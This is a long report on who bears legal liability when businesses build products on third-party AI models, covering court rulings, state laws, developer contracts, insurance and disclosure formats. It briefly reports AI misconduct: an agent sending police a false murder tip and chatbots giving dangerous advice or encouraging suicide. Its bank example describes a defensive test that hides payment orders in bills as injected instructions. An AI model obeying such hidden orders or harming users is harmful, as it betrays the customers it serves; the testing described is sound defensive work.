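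None of the three defendants relied on a developer's safety documents, so these rulings can't settle how much weight a court would give them. Two of the rulings were also about stopping false statements, and none involved a physical injury. Still, all three courts focused on what the company had presented to the public, and a model card for the underlying model wouldn't have addressed that concern.

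Schneier (2026), in *AI and Liability*, gives a good argument for this approach. A company is liable for the mistakes of writers it hires, so if it could escape liability by using AI, it would have a reason to replace them even when the AI was worse. Even a small pharmacy that can't inspect a frontier model can decide what its assistant may answer, while the customer has no control over that.

### What regulators expect

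The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other US bank regulators, acknowledges that a supplier may withhold its code, data or methods, but says the principles still apply. Good practice is to understand how the supplier's model works, have someone inside or outside the bank validate it, and keep checking that it is accurate and suits its purpose. If a bank has customised the model, validation should include documenting, justifying and evaluating the changes, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

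However, a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI from the guidance because they are new and changing quickly. The guidance therefore covers a bank that buys a conventional credit-scoring model, but not one that builds a help desk on Claude. The second bank should still use its general risk practices to choose suitable controls. In July, the regulators had not yet issued their planned request for information on generative AI, as CRA (2026) noted. The guidance isn't enforceable in itself, but regulators can act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices.

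Insurance regulators' rules come closer to covering these products. The US National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin in December 2023, and many states have since issued their own versions. Under the bulletin, insurers should investigate an AI supplier and its system enough to ensure that decisions based on the system meet the legal standards that apply to the insurer itself. Where possible, their contracts should include a right to audit the supplier and require it to cooperate with regulators. A system card could be part of that investigation, but it was written for the public, not to show compliance with a particular state's insurance law.

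The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition from outside suppliers. The Federal Trade Commission alleged that the system wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters, and that Rite Aid had failed to ask the suppliers whether they had tested it for accuracy. Rite Aid settled the case in December 2023. Cleary Gottlieb's *Managing AI Risk* (2026) cites the case to warn company boards that relying on a supplier's claims without independent validation isn't enough. The law firm also advises companies to obtain detailed model cards, which can show a business what claims it needs to check.

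### Laws that reward documented care

Some states have tried to give careful companies a legal defence. The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as deliberately encouraging people to harm themselves or intentionally discriminating against a protected group. A company has a defence if it discovers a violation through its own testing, or if it discovers one through an internal review and otherwise substantially complies with a recognised risk framework, such as the generative AI profile from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

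"Framework" here means the company's own system for managing risk, so a pharmacy can't qualify by pointing to a developer's safety framework, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Texas act, and the defence covers only the act's own penalties. It wouldn't stop an injured customer from suing for negligence, although the same records might help the pharmacy show that it took care.

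Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have gone further. It would have imposed a duty of reasonable care on companies that built or used high-risk AI systems, and offered a defence to those that found and fixed a violation while following NIST's framework or an equivalent. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, before the original took effect. The new law applies from 1 January 2027, unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

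The replacement covers automated tools that materially influence important decisions about people. It drops the duty of care and yearly impact assessments but keeps disclosure and record-keeping duties, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Penalties can reach $20,000 per violation. Until 2030, the attorney general must first give a company 60 days to correct a fixable violation, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology*. Companies therefore now benefit more from fixing violations quickly than from preparing carefully.

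The new law also changes who pays when someone sues over unlawful discrimination. Under the old law, an injured person could have recovered the full amount from either company. Now each pays according to its share of the fault, and the developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or agreed to in a contract, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. A developer's statement of intended uses could therefore hurt a customer who ignored it. If an employer ranked job applicants with a model the developer had never offered for hiring, the employer might bear all the fault.

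California's employment regulations, in force since October 2025, let a court hearing a claim that an automated hiring system discriminated against someone consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they found, and what the employer did about it. The regulations don't guarantee that this evidence will be a defence. A test that found bias could therefore help an employer that fixed the tool but hurt one that kept using it unchanged.

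### Does reading the documents make things worse?

A nervous lawyer might advise the software firm not to read the system card. If the firm's files contain an annotated copy of the Fable 5.1 card's page on wrong answers from memory, the customer's lawyer can show that the firm knew the model tended to guess and still let it answer questions about medicines. In many US states, a claimant who proves that a company consciously disregarded a serious danger can also seek punitive damages, which a company that was only careless would usually avoid.

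Developers face the same problem with their own documents. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* (2026) predicts that in the Nippon Life case against OpenAI, the company's lawyers will present its system card as a warning to users. Nippon Life would reply that liability depends on the product OpenAI built, whatever it disclosed.

But not reading the card is a poor way to avoid this, because courts also consider what a business should have known, and the card is free and public. At two minutes a page, one person could read 200 pages in about seven hours, which is a small burden under Hand's formula. The Hamm court held that a careful company would have anticipated the false answers, so failing to think of them did not help Aesthetify. The allegation that Rite Aid never asked about accuracy suggests that regulators, too, may treat not asking as a failure in itself.

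Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may treat even unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable, and as evidence of weak safeguards. If so, a business that never read the developer's safety documents could still lose on foreseeability, and it would have no record of precautions to show the jury.

Reading the documents therefore probably lowers a business's legal exposure if it acts on them, and may raise it if it doesn't. A business that saves the card to satisfy an auditor and never opens it is probably in the worst position, because the file proves that it had the warning and its staff can't explain how they responded.

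The business doesn't have to fix every weakness the card lists. If the model reads handwriting badly but the assistant accepts only typed questions, a one-line note saying so is enough. For the guessing problem, the software firm could limit the assistant to approved leaflets and send questions about drug combinations to a pharmacist. Its record might contain the page of the card, the change it made, the date, the results of 300 test questions and the name of the pharmacist who checked them. If a customer was still hurt, the firm could use that record to show the court what it knew and what it did.

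## Can the business recover its losses from the developer?

The business can usually recover only a small part of its losses. Suppose a court orders the pharmacy's software firm to pay a customer $1 million because the assistant gave them bad advice about medicines. The firm could claim against the developer under their contract, sue over a false safety statement, or argue that the model was a defective component. But developers' standard contracts cap most claims at about a year's fees, and the cap is hard to avoid.

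### What the contracts promise

The table compares Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, and several Google Cloud documents. An indemnity is a promise to pay for someone else's lawsuit.

| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise about quality | None: the service comes "as is" | The service will match its documentation in all material respects | None beyond specific commitments, such as service levels |
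| Most the developer will normally pay | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | For preview products, $25,000 or the contract's usual limit, whichever is lower |
| Lawsuits the developer covers | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims | Intellectual property claims |
| Lawsuits the customer covers | Claims related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Claims related to its application, its content or a breach of contract | Claims arising from its applications, its data or prohibited uses |

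OpenAI has since updated its agreement. The version in force dates from 1 January 2026 and keeps the 12-month cap, according to ConductAtlas.

The cap can be tiny compared with the harm. At Fable 5's launch prices, the pharmacy's assistant would cost about 7 cents a question. With 10,000 conversations a month and three questions in each, the firm would pay Anthropic about $25,000 a year, or 2.5% of a $1 million award. The firm might not recover even that, because the contract also excludes indirect losses, and Anthropic could argue that damages owed to someone else are indirect. The limits apply to claims of negligence and strict product liability, as far as the law allows.

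The developers' own indemnities mostly cover copyright claims. That makes some sense, because only the developer knows what went into the training data. But these indemnities wouldn't pay for losses from a wrong dose, and they come with conditions. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), a customer loses the indemnity for a model's output if the customer disabled, ignored or didn't use a relevant safety feature. Google's extra indemnity for its model API covers only generally available versions of the models on Google Cloud's list.

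A customer can owe the developer far more under an indemnity than it could recover from the developer. If the injured person sued OpenAI instead of the pharmacy, the May 2025 agreement would require the software firm to pay OpenAI's legal fees and any damages, because the claim relates to the firm's application. The firm's liability would have no limit because the cap doesn't apply to indemnities, while OpenAI's liability to the firm would be capped at a year's payments. Anthropic asks for less, but its customers must still cover claims "related to" their users' inputs. The question about the two medicines is an input, so Anthropic could try to use this clause, except to the extent that the claim arises from Anthropic's own violation of the law.

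Anthropic's customers must decide whether an output suits their purpose and whether a person should review it first. They must also tell their users to check an output's factual claims before relying on them. The pharmacy would therefore need a notice beside the chat window. The German courts in the Hamm and Munich cases weren't persuaded that people know to distrust AI, so the notice may protect Anthropic better than the pharmacy.

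Other terms might exclude the pharmacy's assistant altogether. OpenAI states that its services aren't intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition. Google's Gemini API terms prohibit clinical and safety-critical uses, according to ConductAtlas. Answering a question about combining two medicines could fall under either term, and a firm that wrongly assumed its use was allowed could face a claim for breach of contract as well as its customer's lawsuit.

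One Google Cloud clause limits due diligence. Customers may run benchmark tests on Google Cloud services but may not let a third party do so. They may publish the results only if they include everything needed to repeat the tests and let Google test the customers' own products in return. A firm that wants an outside laboratory to test its assistant should ask Google first.

Customers also bear the risk of interruptions. Under its current terms, Anthropic owes nothing for losses caused by a suspension, including one required by law. A business that lost sales during an outage like Fable 5's in June, which lasted almost three weeks, would have no contractual claim for those losses.

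Large buyers can negotiate their terms, but a small software firm normally accepts the standard ones by clicking a button. In the version of OpenAI's agreement that the US government approved in April 2026, the liability cap doesn't apply to fraud or to death or injury caused by OpenAI's negligence, and the government doesn't have to indemnify OpenAI. But an addendum for OpenAI's government-accredited service sets stricter conditions for use. For example, an agency's chatbot must stick to set topics or draw on trusted documents, and the agency must screen its traffic for abuse.

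### Is the system card part of the contract?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names system cards among the documents that make up its contract. Anthropic lists its usage policy, regional policy, service-specific terms, data addendum and price page, along with anything else the contract incorporates, and says that together these replace all other understandings about the service. In contract text it uses with government buyers, Google disclaims any representation about content available through its services.

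Customers' best argument is based on OpenAI's promise about documentation. The agreement defines "Documentation" as what OpenAI "provides to Customer or otherwise makes publicly available". A system card is a public document about the model, so a customer could argue that the model must perform as its card describes. OpenAI could reply that "documentation" ordinarily means technical manuals, and that the same agreement disclaims any promise of accuracy. A card also reports the results of past tests, which a customer's bad result doesn't contradict. Even if the customer won, the liability cap would normally limit what it could recover.

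A buyer can make a model card binding by copying it into the contract. TianPan.co's *The Model Card Your Procurement Team Treated Like a Datasheet*, a practitioner's blog post from June 2026, warns sellers about this. A researcher writes a phrase such as "intended use: general question answering" as a description, but a customer's lawyer who copies it into a contract schedule can later treat it as a promise. Test scores are even riskier for the seller, who may have replaced both the model and the test by the time the customer complains.

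The software firm takes on a risk as a seller if it assures the pharmacy that the assistant "declines 95% of harmful requests" because it read something similar in a model card. That assurance is the firm's own promise. The pharmacy can sue the firm for breaking it, but the firm has no matching promise from Anthropic.

### Suing over a false statement

A business can also sue for misrepresentation, which means causing someone a loss through a false statement. California law governs the standard contracts of both Anthropic and OpenAI for most customers outside Europe. There, the business would have to prove that:

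- the developer made a false statement about an important fact
- the developer knew it was false (fraud), or had no reasonable grounds for believing it (negligent misrepresentation)
- the developer meant customers to rely on it
- the business did rely on it, and reasonably so
- the business lost money as a result

Most businesses probably fail the fourth test because they never opened the card. For those that did read it, much depends on which statement in it they relied on. The second and third statements below are hypothetical.

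| Statement | Would it support a claim? |
|---|---|
| "The model gave no harmful help in 94.67% of our tests" | Only if the developer misreported the tests. A worse result in the firm's own product doesn't make the statement false. |
| "We monitor all API traffic for misuse" | More likely. It is a fact about the present, and the customer can't check it. |
| "We consider the risk low" | Rarely. It is an opinion, so the firm would have to show that the developer didn't hold it or implied facts that weren't true. |

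The surrounding text makes the business's reliance on the first statement harder to justify. The Fable 5.1 card gives different results for the API and claude.ai, advises customers to add safeguards, and doesn't claim to cover anyone else's product. A court would expect a software company to notice these details. It would be harder to blame the business for believing the statement about monitoring, since no test it could have run would have revealed the truth.

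The contract's disclaimers also matter less if the developer lied. California law doesn't let a company use a contract to escape responsibility for its own fraud. In 2025 the state's supreme court confirmed, in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products*, that the same law prevents a company from capping damages for injuries it caused wilfully. The caps still apply if a false statement was honest but careless, because they cover negligence.

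The closest precedent is a 2004 case in which the California Supreme Court let Robinson Helicopter sue its clutch supplier, Dana, for fraud as well as breach of contract. The clutches let a helicopter's rotor keep turning after an engine failure so that the pilot can land. Dana changed how it made them without telling Robinson, but kept certifying that they met the agreed specification. Many failed, and Robinson had to replace them. The court allowed the fraud claim partly because the false certificates had exposed Robinson to claims from anyone hurt in a crash.

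A software firm would be in a similar position if a developer knowingly gave it false assurances about a safeguard. But Dana issued its certificates to meet Robinson's requirements, and they covered the parts Robinson bought, whereas a system card is a general publication about a model in test conditions. The developer errors that have come to light also look more like carelessness than fraud. For example, Anthropic took eleven months to notice that its bioweapon filters were off for some contractors, so a customer would struggle to prove that Anthropic had knowingly misled anyone during that time. Few customers could show that the lapse cost them money.

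The standard contracts send most disputes to private arbitration, so rulings on these questions may not become public for a long time, if ever.

### When the model is a defective component

Product liability law lets a person injured by a defective product sue its manufacturer, even if they have no contract with the manufacturer. In the US, a component supplier is generally liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm, or if the supplier substantially took part in building it into the finished product and that integration made the product defective.

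A developer that sells API access on standard terms usually does not help design the customer's product. The injured person would have to show that the model itself was defective, and the developer would blame the system prompt or the leaflets. The software firm could test this by asking the model the same question without the system prompt or leaflets. If the model then answers correctly, the fault is probably the firm's own.

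Megan Garcia sued the companion chatbot company Character.AI and Google in 2024 after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had used Character.AI's chatbot intensively. Character.AI's founders had worked on the underlying technology at Google. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let Garcia proceed with her claim that Google was liable as a component manufacturer, because she had alleged that Google helped integrate its models into the app.

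That ruling only allowed the claim to go forward, assuming her allegations were true. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court decided whether Google was liable. Character.AI has since filed for bankruptcy, according to *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* (Kahn, 2026). When the company that sold the product can't pay, injured people have more reason to pursue its suppliers.

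The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes such claims easier. It has been in force since December 2024 and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software as a product, and a digital service that the product needs to work can count as a component. That probably includes a model that the assistant reaches through an API.

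If the pharmacy's assistant injured someone in the EU, that person could claim full compensation from either the software firm or the developer, provided a defect in the model had made the assistant defective. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company refuses. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the assistant's design.

The directive compensates people, not companies, so the firm couldn't use it to recover lost profits. Under US product liability law, a buyer also generally has to rely on its contract to recover purely financial losses. But if the firm had paid an injured person in the EU, it could seek a contribution from the developer under national law. The developer may still try to rely on the liability cap in its contract, because the directive's ban on terms that limit an injured person's claim doesn't extend to the firm.

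### The states' suits against OpenAI

Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida did in June. They allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The complaints allege that the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states on policies for the whole industry.

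A deception claim is attractive to a state because the state usually has to prove only that a statement was likely to mislead people. It doesn't usually have to prove that any particular person relied on the statement, which is the hardest part of a misrepresentation claim.

Consumer protection law helps business customers much less. The suits concern what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT, while businesses buy the API under a contract full of disclaimers. Some states let businesses sue under their consumer laws, with limits. Texas, for example, excludes business buyers with assets of $25 million or more, and California's unfair competition law lets a business recover money it paid but not damages.

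The suits could still help businesses indirectly. If they produce evidence that OpenAI knew a safety statement was false, a business could use it to support a fraud claim over the same statement. A settlement might also require clearer statements in future, as the Pieces Technologies settlement did.

### Proposals to change who pays

Strict liability would make developers pay for harm whether or not they had been careless. Kahn compares it to the rule in many places that tiger owners must pay if their animal hurts someone, whatever precautions they took. He reports that the idea has gained support amid a series of incidents involving AI agents. In one, an Anthropic research agent sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder.

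The main argument for strict liability, which would make a developer pay for harm even if it wasn't careless, is that outsiders can hardly ever prove carelessness, because the evidence is inside the company. Strict liability would give the developer a reason to look for dangers itself, including ones no regulator had thought of. Insurers would also have a reason to check its work.

Kahn lists three drawbacks of strict liability. It might push developers into their customers' markets, which should concern downstream businesses most. A developer liable for everything that pharmacies' suppliers do with its model might prefer to sell pharmacies an assistant itself. Strict liability might also restrict open-source AI, because open-source developers can't control what people do with their models or charge for the risk. And it might not work, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs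 more than the company is worth.

Strict liability also wouldn't necessarily move the cost away from the software firm. If an injured person won against OpenAI, OpenAI could require the firm to reimburse it under the indemnity for customer applications. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, is meant to address this. It would let people sue developers over defective AI products, including on grounds that don't require proof of carelessness, and would stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers.

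Senators from both parties renewed the push for liability around the end of September 2026, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. They want companies that use advanced models, as well as those that make them, to face civil and criminal liability, so a downstream business could end up with more liability.

Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead make a developer immune from civil suits over its model's errors when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer used the model to serve a client. In return, the developer would have to publish a model card, the main instructions that govern the model's behaviour, and the model's known failures and limits. It would have to update these within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. The immunity would not cover recklessness or wilful misconduct.

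Supporters of immunity can argue that professionals already take responsibility for their tools, and that immunity would give developers a strong reason to disclose failures they now keep quiet about. An accurate list of known failures might be more useful to a careful clinic than a slim chance of recovering its losses in a lawsuit.

The clinic would bear the cost of any failure, including failures it couldn't have detected. The bill doesn't require independent verification of the card. A developer could also list every failure it could imagine, which would satisfy its lawyers but give a doctor very little useful information. The pharmacy's public assistant wouldn't qualify, because its users are customers, but a similar tool for pharmacists might.

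Neither bill has become law. Both will lapse on 3 January 2027, when the current Congress ends, unless it passes them first.

### What insurers cover

A business that can't recover its losses from the developer may turn to its own insurer. Many ordinary policies don't mention AI, so whether they cover losses caused by AI errors depends on their general wording. Insurers have started to exclude these losses explicitly.

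Verisk, which writes standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The broadest one for general liability policies removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. A pharmacy with this exclusion would probably have to pay for the medicine error from its own funds.

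W. R. Berkley, a large US insurer, drafted an even wider exclusion for policies that cover directors and professional services. It applies to claims arising from the use, deployment or development of AI "by any person or entity", even if another company trained the model. It also excludes claims about a company's own statements on AI. If the software firm repeated a developer's safety statement to its customers and the statement proved false, the exclusion could remove the firm's cover for the resulting lawsuit.

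Some insurers sell separate cover for AI errors, but they want evidence about the particular system. Munich Re, which has offered such cover since 2018, assesses an AI system's performance before setting a price. Armilla, which launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025, also tests the system first, and covers losses caused by performance falling below the level it measured. If a chatbot gave correct answers 95% of the time when tested and a new model version cut that to 85%, the policy could cover the resulting losses. A developer's system card can't provide the starting figure, so the software firm would need test results from its own assistant.

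## What disclosure would serve the businesses that build on these models?

A useful disclosure would state the conditions under which each safety claim holds, so that a business could check whether its product meets them. Engineers call these conditions assumptions of use. For example, a developer might report a low rate of harmful answers that applies only to products that keep a certain filter on. The developer would also list what it hadn't tested and warn customers when any of this changed.

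Other industries already sell parts and services with documents like this, because their suppliers can't foresee every use either.

### How other industries do it

Companies that run payroll or store files for other businesses often give customers a SOC 2 report, a security audit that follows standards from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. It works like this:

1. The supplier describes its service and the controls that protect customers' data.
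2. The supplier lists the controls that it expects each customer to operate.
3. An independent accountant tests the supplier's controls, often over six to twelve months, and records any failures.
4. The customer gets the report, usually under a confidentiality agreement, and checks that it operates the controls on its list.

The report includes a list for the customer because some safeguards require action by both companies. A payroll supplier can encrypt salary records and restrict its own staff, but it doesn't know when a customer dismisses a manager. The report therefore lists closing old accounts as the customer's job. If the customer forgets, the former manager could redirect a month's wages even if all the supplier's controls work.

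System cards contain a few items like this, such as Anthropic's advice to put safeguards in the system prompt, but don't collect them in a list. SOC 2 has a gap too, because the accountant doesn't test the customer's controls. A business can have a clean report on its supplier and still leave its own old accounts open.

Makers of car parts have a problem closer to a model developer's. A company that designs a chip for braking systems often doesn't know which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, lets the company write down what it assumes about the car, then design and test the chip to be safe under those assumptions. An assessor can certify the chip on that basis. The company lists the assumptions in a safety manual, and the carmaker has to verify that each one holds for its car.

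For instance, the manual might assume that a separate circuit will shut the system down safely within 10 milliseconds if the chip stops responding. If the carmaker's circuit takes 50 milliseconds, the chip's certificate doesn't cover that car. The carmaker can fit a faster circuit, get the chip changed, or show that 50 milliseconds is still safe.

This is probably the best approach for AI to copy, because the carmaker discovers the mismatch before selling the car. But chip engineers understand chip failures well enough to write a fairly complete list of assumptions, and nobody could do that for a language model. Few developers would have thought to warn customers that harmless training in English and Chinese could weaken a model's refusals in Korean. A product could therefore meet every assumption and still fail, although the developer's results would at least be relevant to it.

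In the US, a supplier of a hazardous chemical must provide a safety data sheet with the first shipment. The sheet has 16 sections in a fixed order, so a worker who splashes a chemical in their eyes can turn to section 4 for first aid, whichever company made the chemical.

The EU goes further for many hazardous chemicals that companies make or import in large amounts. The supplier must attach descriptions of the uses it has assessed, with conditions such as ventilation and gloves. The buyer, which EU law calls a "downstream user", must check that its own use is among the assessed uses. If a furniture factory sprays a solvent that the supplier assessed only for use with a brush, the factory can switch to brushes, ask the supplier to assess spraying, find another product or carry out its own assessment.

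If the supplier learns of a new hazard, it must send an updated sheet to everyone it supplied in the previous 12 months. AI developers promise their customers nothing this broad. Yet an AI customer needs such notices more than the furniture factory does, because a developer can change a model's filters overnight, while a solvent stays the same after delivery.

### What the AI proposals would tell a business

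Researchers have proposed several new formats for AI, and each answers a different question.

Chae and colleagues propose a safety card, a form that developers of open-weight models fill in. It is most useful for finding out what nobody has tested. The developer describes separately how the model responds to harmful requests that are direct, are rephrased, involve role-play, escalate over a conversation or use jailbreaks, and records the size and date of the test. The developer also ticks boxes for gaps, such as not having tested the model with tools or across languages. A bank that wanted an assistant to move money could see that a model had not been tested with tools and rule it out within minutes.

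The form's "deployment assumptions" describe what the developer expects after release, such as that customers will fine-tune the model and that nobody will monitor it. They aren't conditions for the buyer to meet. Chae and colleagues also make numerical test results optional, because they consider a model's origins more important. A bank would probably consider the test results more important. Chae and colleagues leave it to future work to measure whether documents like theirs reduce misuse.

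A business that wants to know what has already gone wrong, and whether anyone has fixed it, would prefer the "hazard-aware" system card proposed in *Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025). Every known safety problem would get a number, much as security researchers number software flaws. The card would list each problem, the safeguard against it and the version that fixed it.

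Their invented example is a health chatbot. Users find they can get dangerous medical advice by asking about celebrities' wellness habits. The company gives the problem the ID ASH-2025-0142, strengthens a filter, adds a line to the system prompt and publishes version 1.3 of the card with all of this in a change log. Because the card is also a data file, a customer's software could read it and block an update if a listed problem had no fix, or if a filter had gone back to an older version.

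This would suit the pharmacy well, since the card covers the finished product and not just the model. But no central body assigns the numbers. Sidhpurwala and colleagues suggest that each company number its own problems for now, and concede that this could cause overlaps and confusion. A company that looked hard for problems would have a longer list than one that didn't, so buyers shouldn't compare products by list length.

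Model maps trace where a model came from. *Model Maps* (Hong, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) covers 15 families of models, using information collected by hand from technical publications. It records 1,161 ingredients (models, datasets, websites and tests) and 2,778 links between them, with some ingredients as many as nine steps back.

The maps revealed problems that a buyer would struggle to notice. The makers of OLMo 3 avoided using Meta's Llama models directly because of Llama's licence, but their training data included questions that a Llama model had rewritten several steps earlier. An early version of Claude 4 repeated false statements by Claude 3 because Anthropic had accidentally collected Claude 3's output from the web and trained the new model on it.

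A map could help a company that must avoid certain licences or countries of origin. It would help a bank much less, because the bank can't tell from a model's ancestry how often the model will send money to the wrong person. Closed models also had relatively small maps because their developers disclosed less, so a simple map may be incomplete.

### Risk reports for a particular use

The fourth proposal addresses the question most businesses start with, which is what could go wrong if they use a model for a particular job. *RiskRAG* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) is a system that writes a risk report automatically. It finds similar models' cards and real incidents involving the same kind of task. It then adapts the risks they describe to the model, links them to likely uses, ranks them and suggests precautions.

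Rao and colleagues needed such a system because most model cards were little help. Of 450,000 cards on Hugging Face, only 14% mentioned risks, and 96% of those had risk sections copied from other cards.

They also tested their reports on people, by asking them to compare each report with the risk sections of an ordinary model card.

| Participants | Task | Preferred the new report |
|---|---|---|
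| 50 developers | Ask a manager to approve a model for a hiring chatbot | 74% |
| 38 developers | Choose between two models for a media company | 58% |
| 40 designers | Choose between two models for a media company | 63% |
| 37 media professionals | Choose between two models for a media company | 70% |

In the hiring task, the new report's biggest advantages were in covering a wide range of risks (4.46 against 3.40 on a five-point scale) and suggesting clear precautions (4.08 against 3.08). Participants also rated it slightly higher for relevance to the task (4.27 against 4.04), but the difference wasn't statistically significant. This is a little disappointing, since the format is mainly meant to make reports relevant to a particular use.

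In the media tasks, developers and designers gave significantly better explanations for their choices after reading the new report. Developers and media professionals became less confident after reading either document. Rao and colleagues interpret this drop in confidence as caution, and they may well be right, because participants wrote about testing for bias and training staff.

The results don't show that people chose better models, because Rao and colleagues picked pairs with no right answer so they could measure only how well people explained their choices. The 58% among developers is 22 people out of 38, close to an even split. The study also required everyone to read the report, but a busy buyer might not open it.

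The reports also contain risks that nobody has observed in the model. In an early check against popular model cards, the system found 75% of the risks that developers had listed, but only 20% of the risks it produced were on those lists. Some of the others were probably real risks that the developer had left out, as Rao and colleagues found when they examined ten cards by hand. A bank could use such a report to decide what to test, but not as evidence of how the model behaves.

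None of these formats is built around conditions that the buyer has to verify, as the brake chip's manual is.

### A bank assistant that can move money

Suppose a software firm builds an assistant that lets a bank's customers check balances, pay bills and transfer money by chat. The developer of the underlying model claims that in fewer than 0.1% of its test conversations, the model tried to make a transfer the customer hadn't requested. A useful disclosure would attach assumptions of use to that claim, perhaps these five.

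| Assumption of use | Test | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| The bank's systems limit the assistant to the logged-in customer's accounts | Send requests for other people's accounts straight to those systems, which must refuse all of them | The bank's security team |
| No money moves until the customer confirms the payee and amount on a screen that the model can't change | Send transfer orders with no confirmation, or with a different amount from the confirmed one | The bank's payments team |
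| The developer's filter for hidden instructions is on | Hide orders such as "send $500 to this account" in bills and payment references, and count the transfers that the model attempts | The software firm, using types of attack supplied by the developer |
| Customers write in English or Spanish | Run the same conversations in both languages, and check that messages in other languages go to staff | The software firm, with fluent speakers |
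| The product uses the model version, filters and backup model named in the disclosure | Compare the model name in each reply with an approved list, and repeat a sample of conversations every week | The software firm, which alerts the bank to any change |

The tests of account access and confirmation deliberately leave out the model, because the bank's systems have to refuse a bad order whatever the model does.

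If an assumption doesn't hold, the bank has much the same choices as the carmaker. Suppose a tenth of its customers write in Polish, which the developer didn't test. The bank can send those customers to staff, ask the developer for results in Polish, or have the software firm run the tests in Polish.

The firm also has to test the finished assistant, since the 0.1% figure may not hold for it even if the assumptions are met. The firm can script customer conversations, connect the assistant to accounts with fake money, and have a program compare each transfer the model attempts with what the scripted customer asked for.

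The number of conversations it needs follows from a short calculation. If the assistant fails at a rate p, the chance of n independent conversations with no failures is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this comes to about 5%. An assistant that failed 0.1% of the time would therefore have only a 5% chance of passing 3,000 trials without a failure. If the firm's assistant does pass them all, the firm can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. This is the rule of three, the shortcut that also gives the 300,000 summaries a hospital would need to check Pieces' error rate:

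n ≈ 3 ÷ p

A single failure would break the result. A firm that wanted to allow for one would have to plan about 4,750 trials instead.

The 3,000 conversations would cost about $630 at Fable 5's launch prices, assuming three questions in each. They also have to resemble what real customers write. If the firm rewords 30 conversations 100 times each, it will learn mostly about those 30 situations.

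Even a test with no failures doesn't rule out many failures in use. If the bank's customers have a million conversations a month, a failure rate just below 0.1% would mean nearly 1,000 unrequested transfers a month. The true number could be far lower, but the test can't show that. To support a claim of at most ten a month, the firm would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. A bank could afford the API fees of about $63,000, but it would be hard to write that many realistic conversations that differ meaningfully from one another.

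The bank can reduce the harm more cheaply with the confirmation screen. If customers spotted 99 out of 100 wrong transfers there, only ten of the 1,000 failures would go through. With a limit of $200 on payments to new payees, ten such payments would cost at most $2,000. The bank would have to measure how often customers notice wrong transfers, because many people press "confirm" without reading.

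### A disclosure rule that the US tried and dropped

The US has already required similar disclosure for software that helps clinicians make decisions. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the health department, certifies electronic record systems. More than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified systems, according to National Law Review. In January 2024, ONC (2024) published a rule that added transparency requirements for predictive tools, such as those that warn clinicians a patient may be developing sepsis.

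From January 2025, a company that supplied such a tool with its certified software had to give users 31 pieces of information, called "source attributes". They included who had built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it worked and what its known risks were. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists intended and out-of-scope uses, which are close to assumptions of use. Users had to be able to reach a plain-language description on screen or through a link. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

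On 29 December 2025, less than a year after the requirement took effect, ONC proposed removing it. According to the law firm Reed Smith, the agency said the requirement had not been shown to be clinically useful. ONC finalized the removal in October 2026, and it takes effect on 28 December. *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements* (Landi, 2026) reports that the agency cut 14 of the 60 certification criteria instead of the 34 it had proposed. The agency still dropped the 31 items, and it also ended a duty to manage the tools' risks.

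ONC's main evidence was that clinicians rarely opened these "model cards" while caring for patients. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, accepts this but gives no figure for how rarely. The claim is plausible, because a doctor on a night shift has little time to read about a tool's training data and can't replace the tool anyway.

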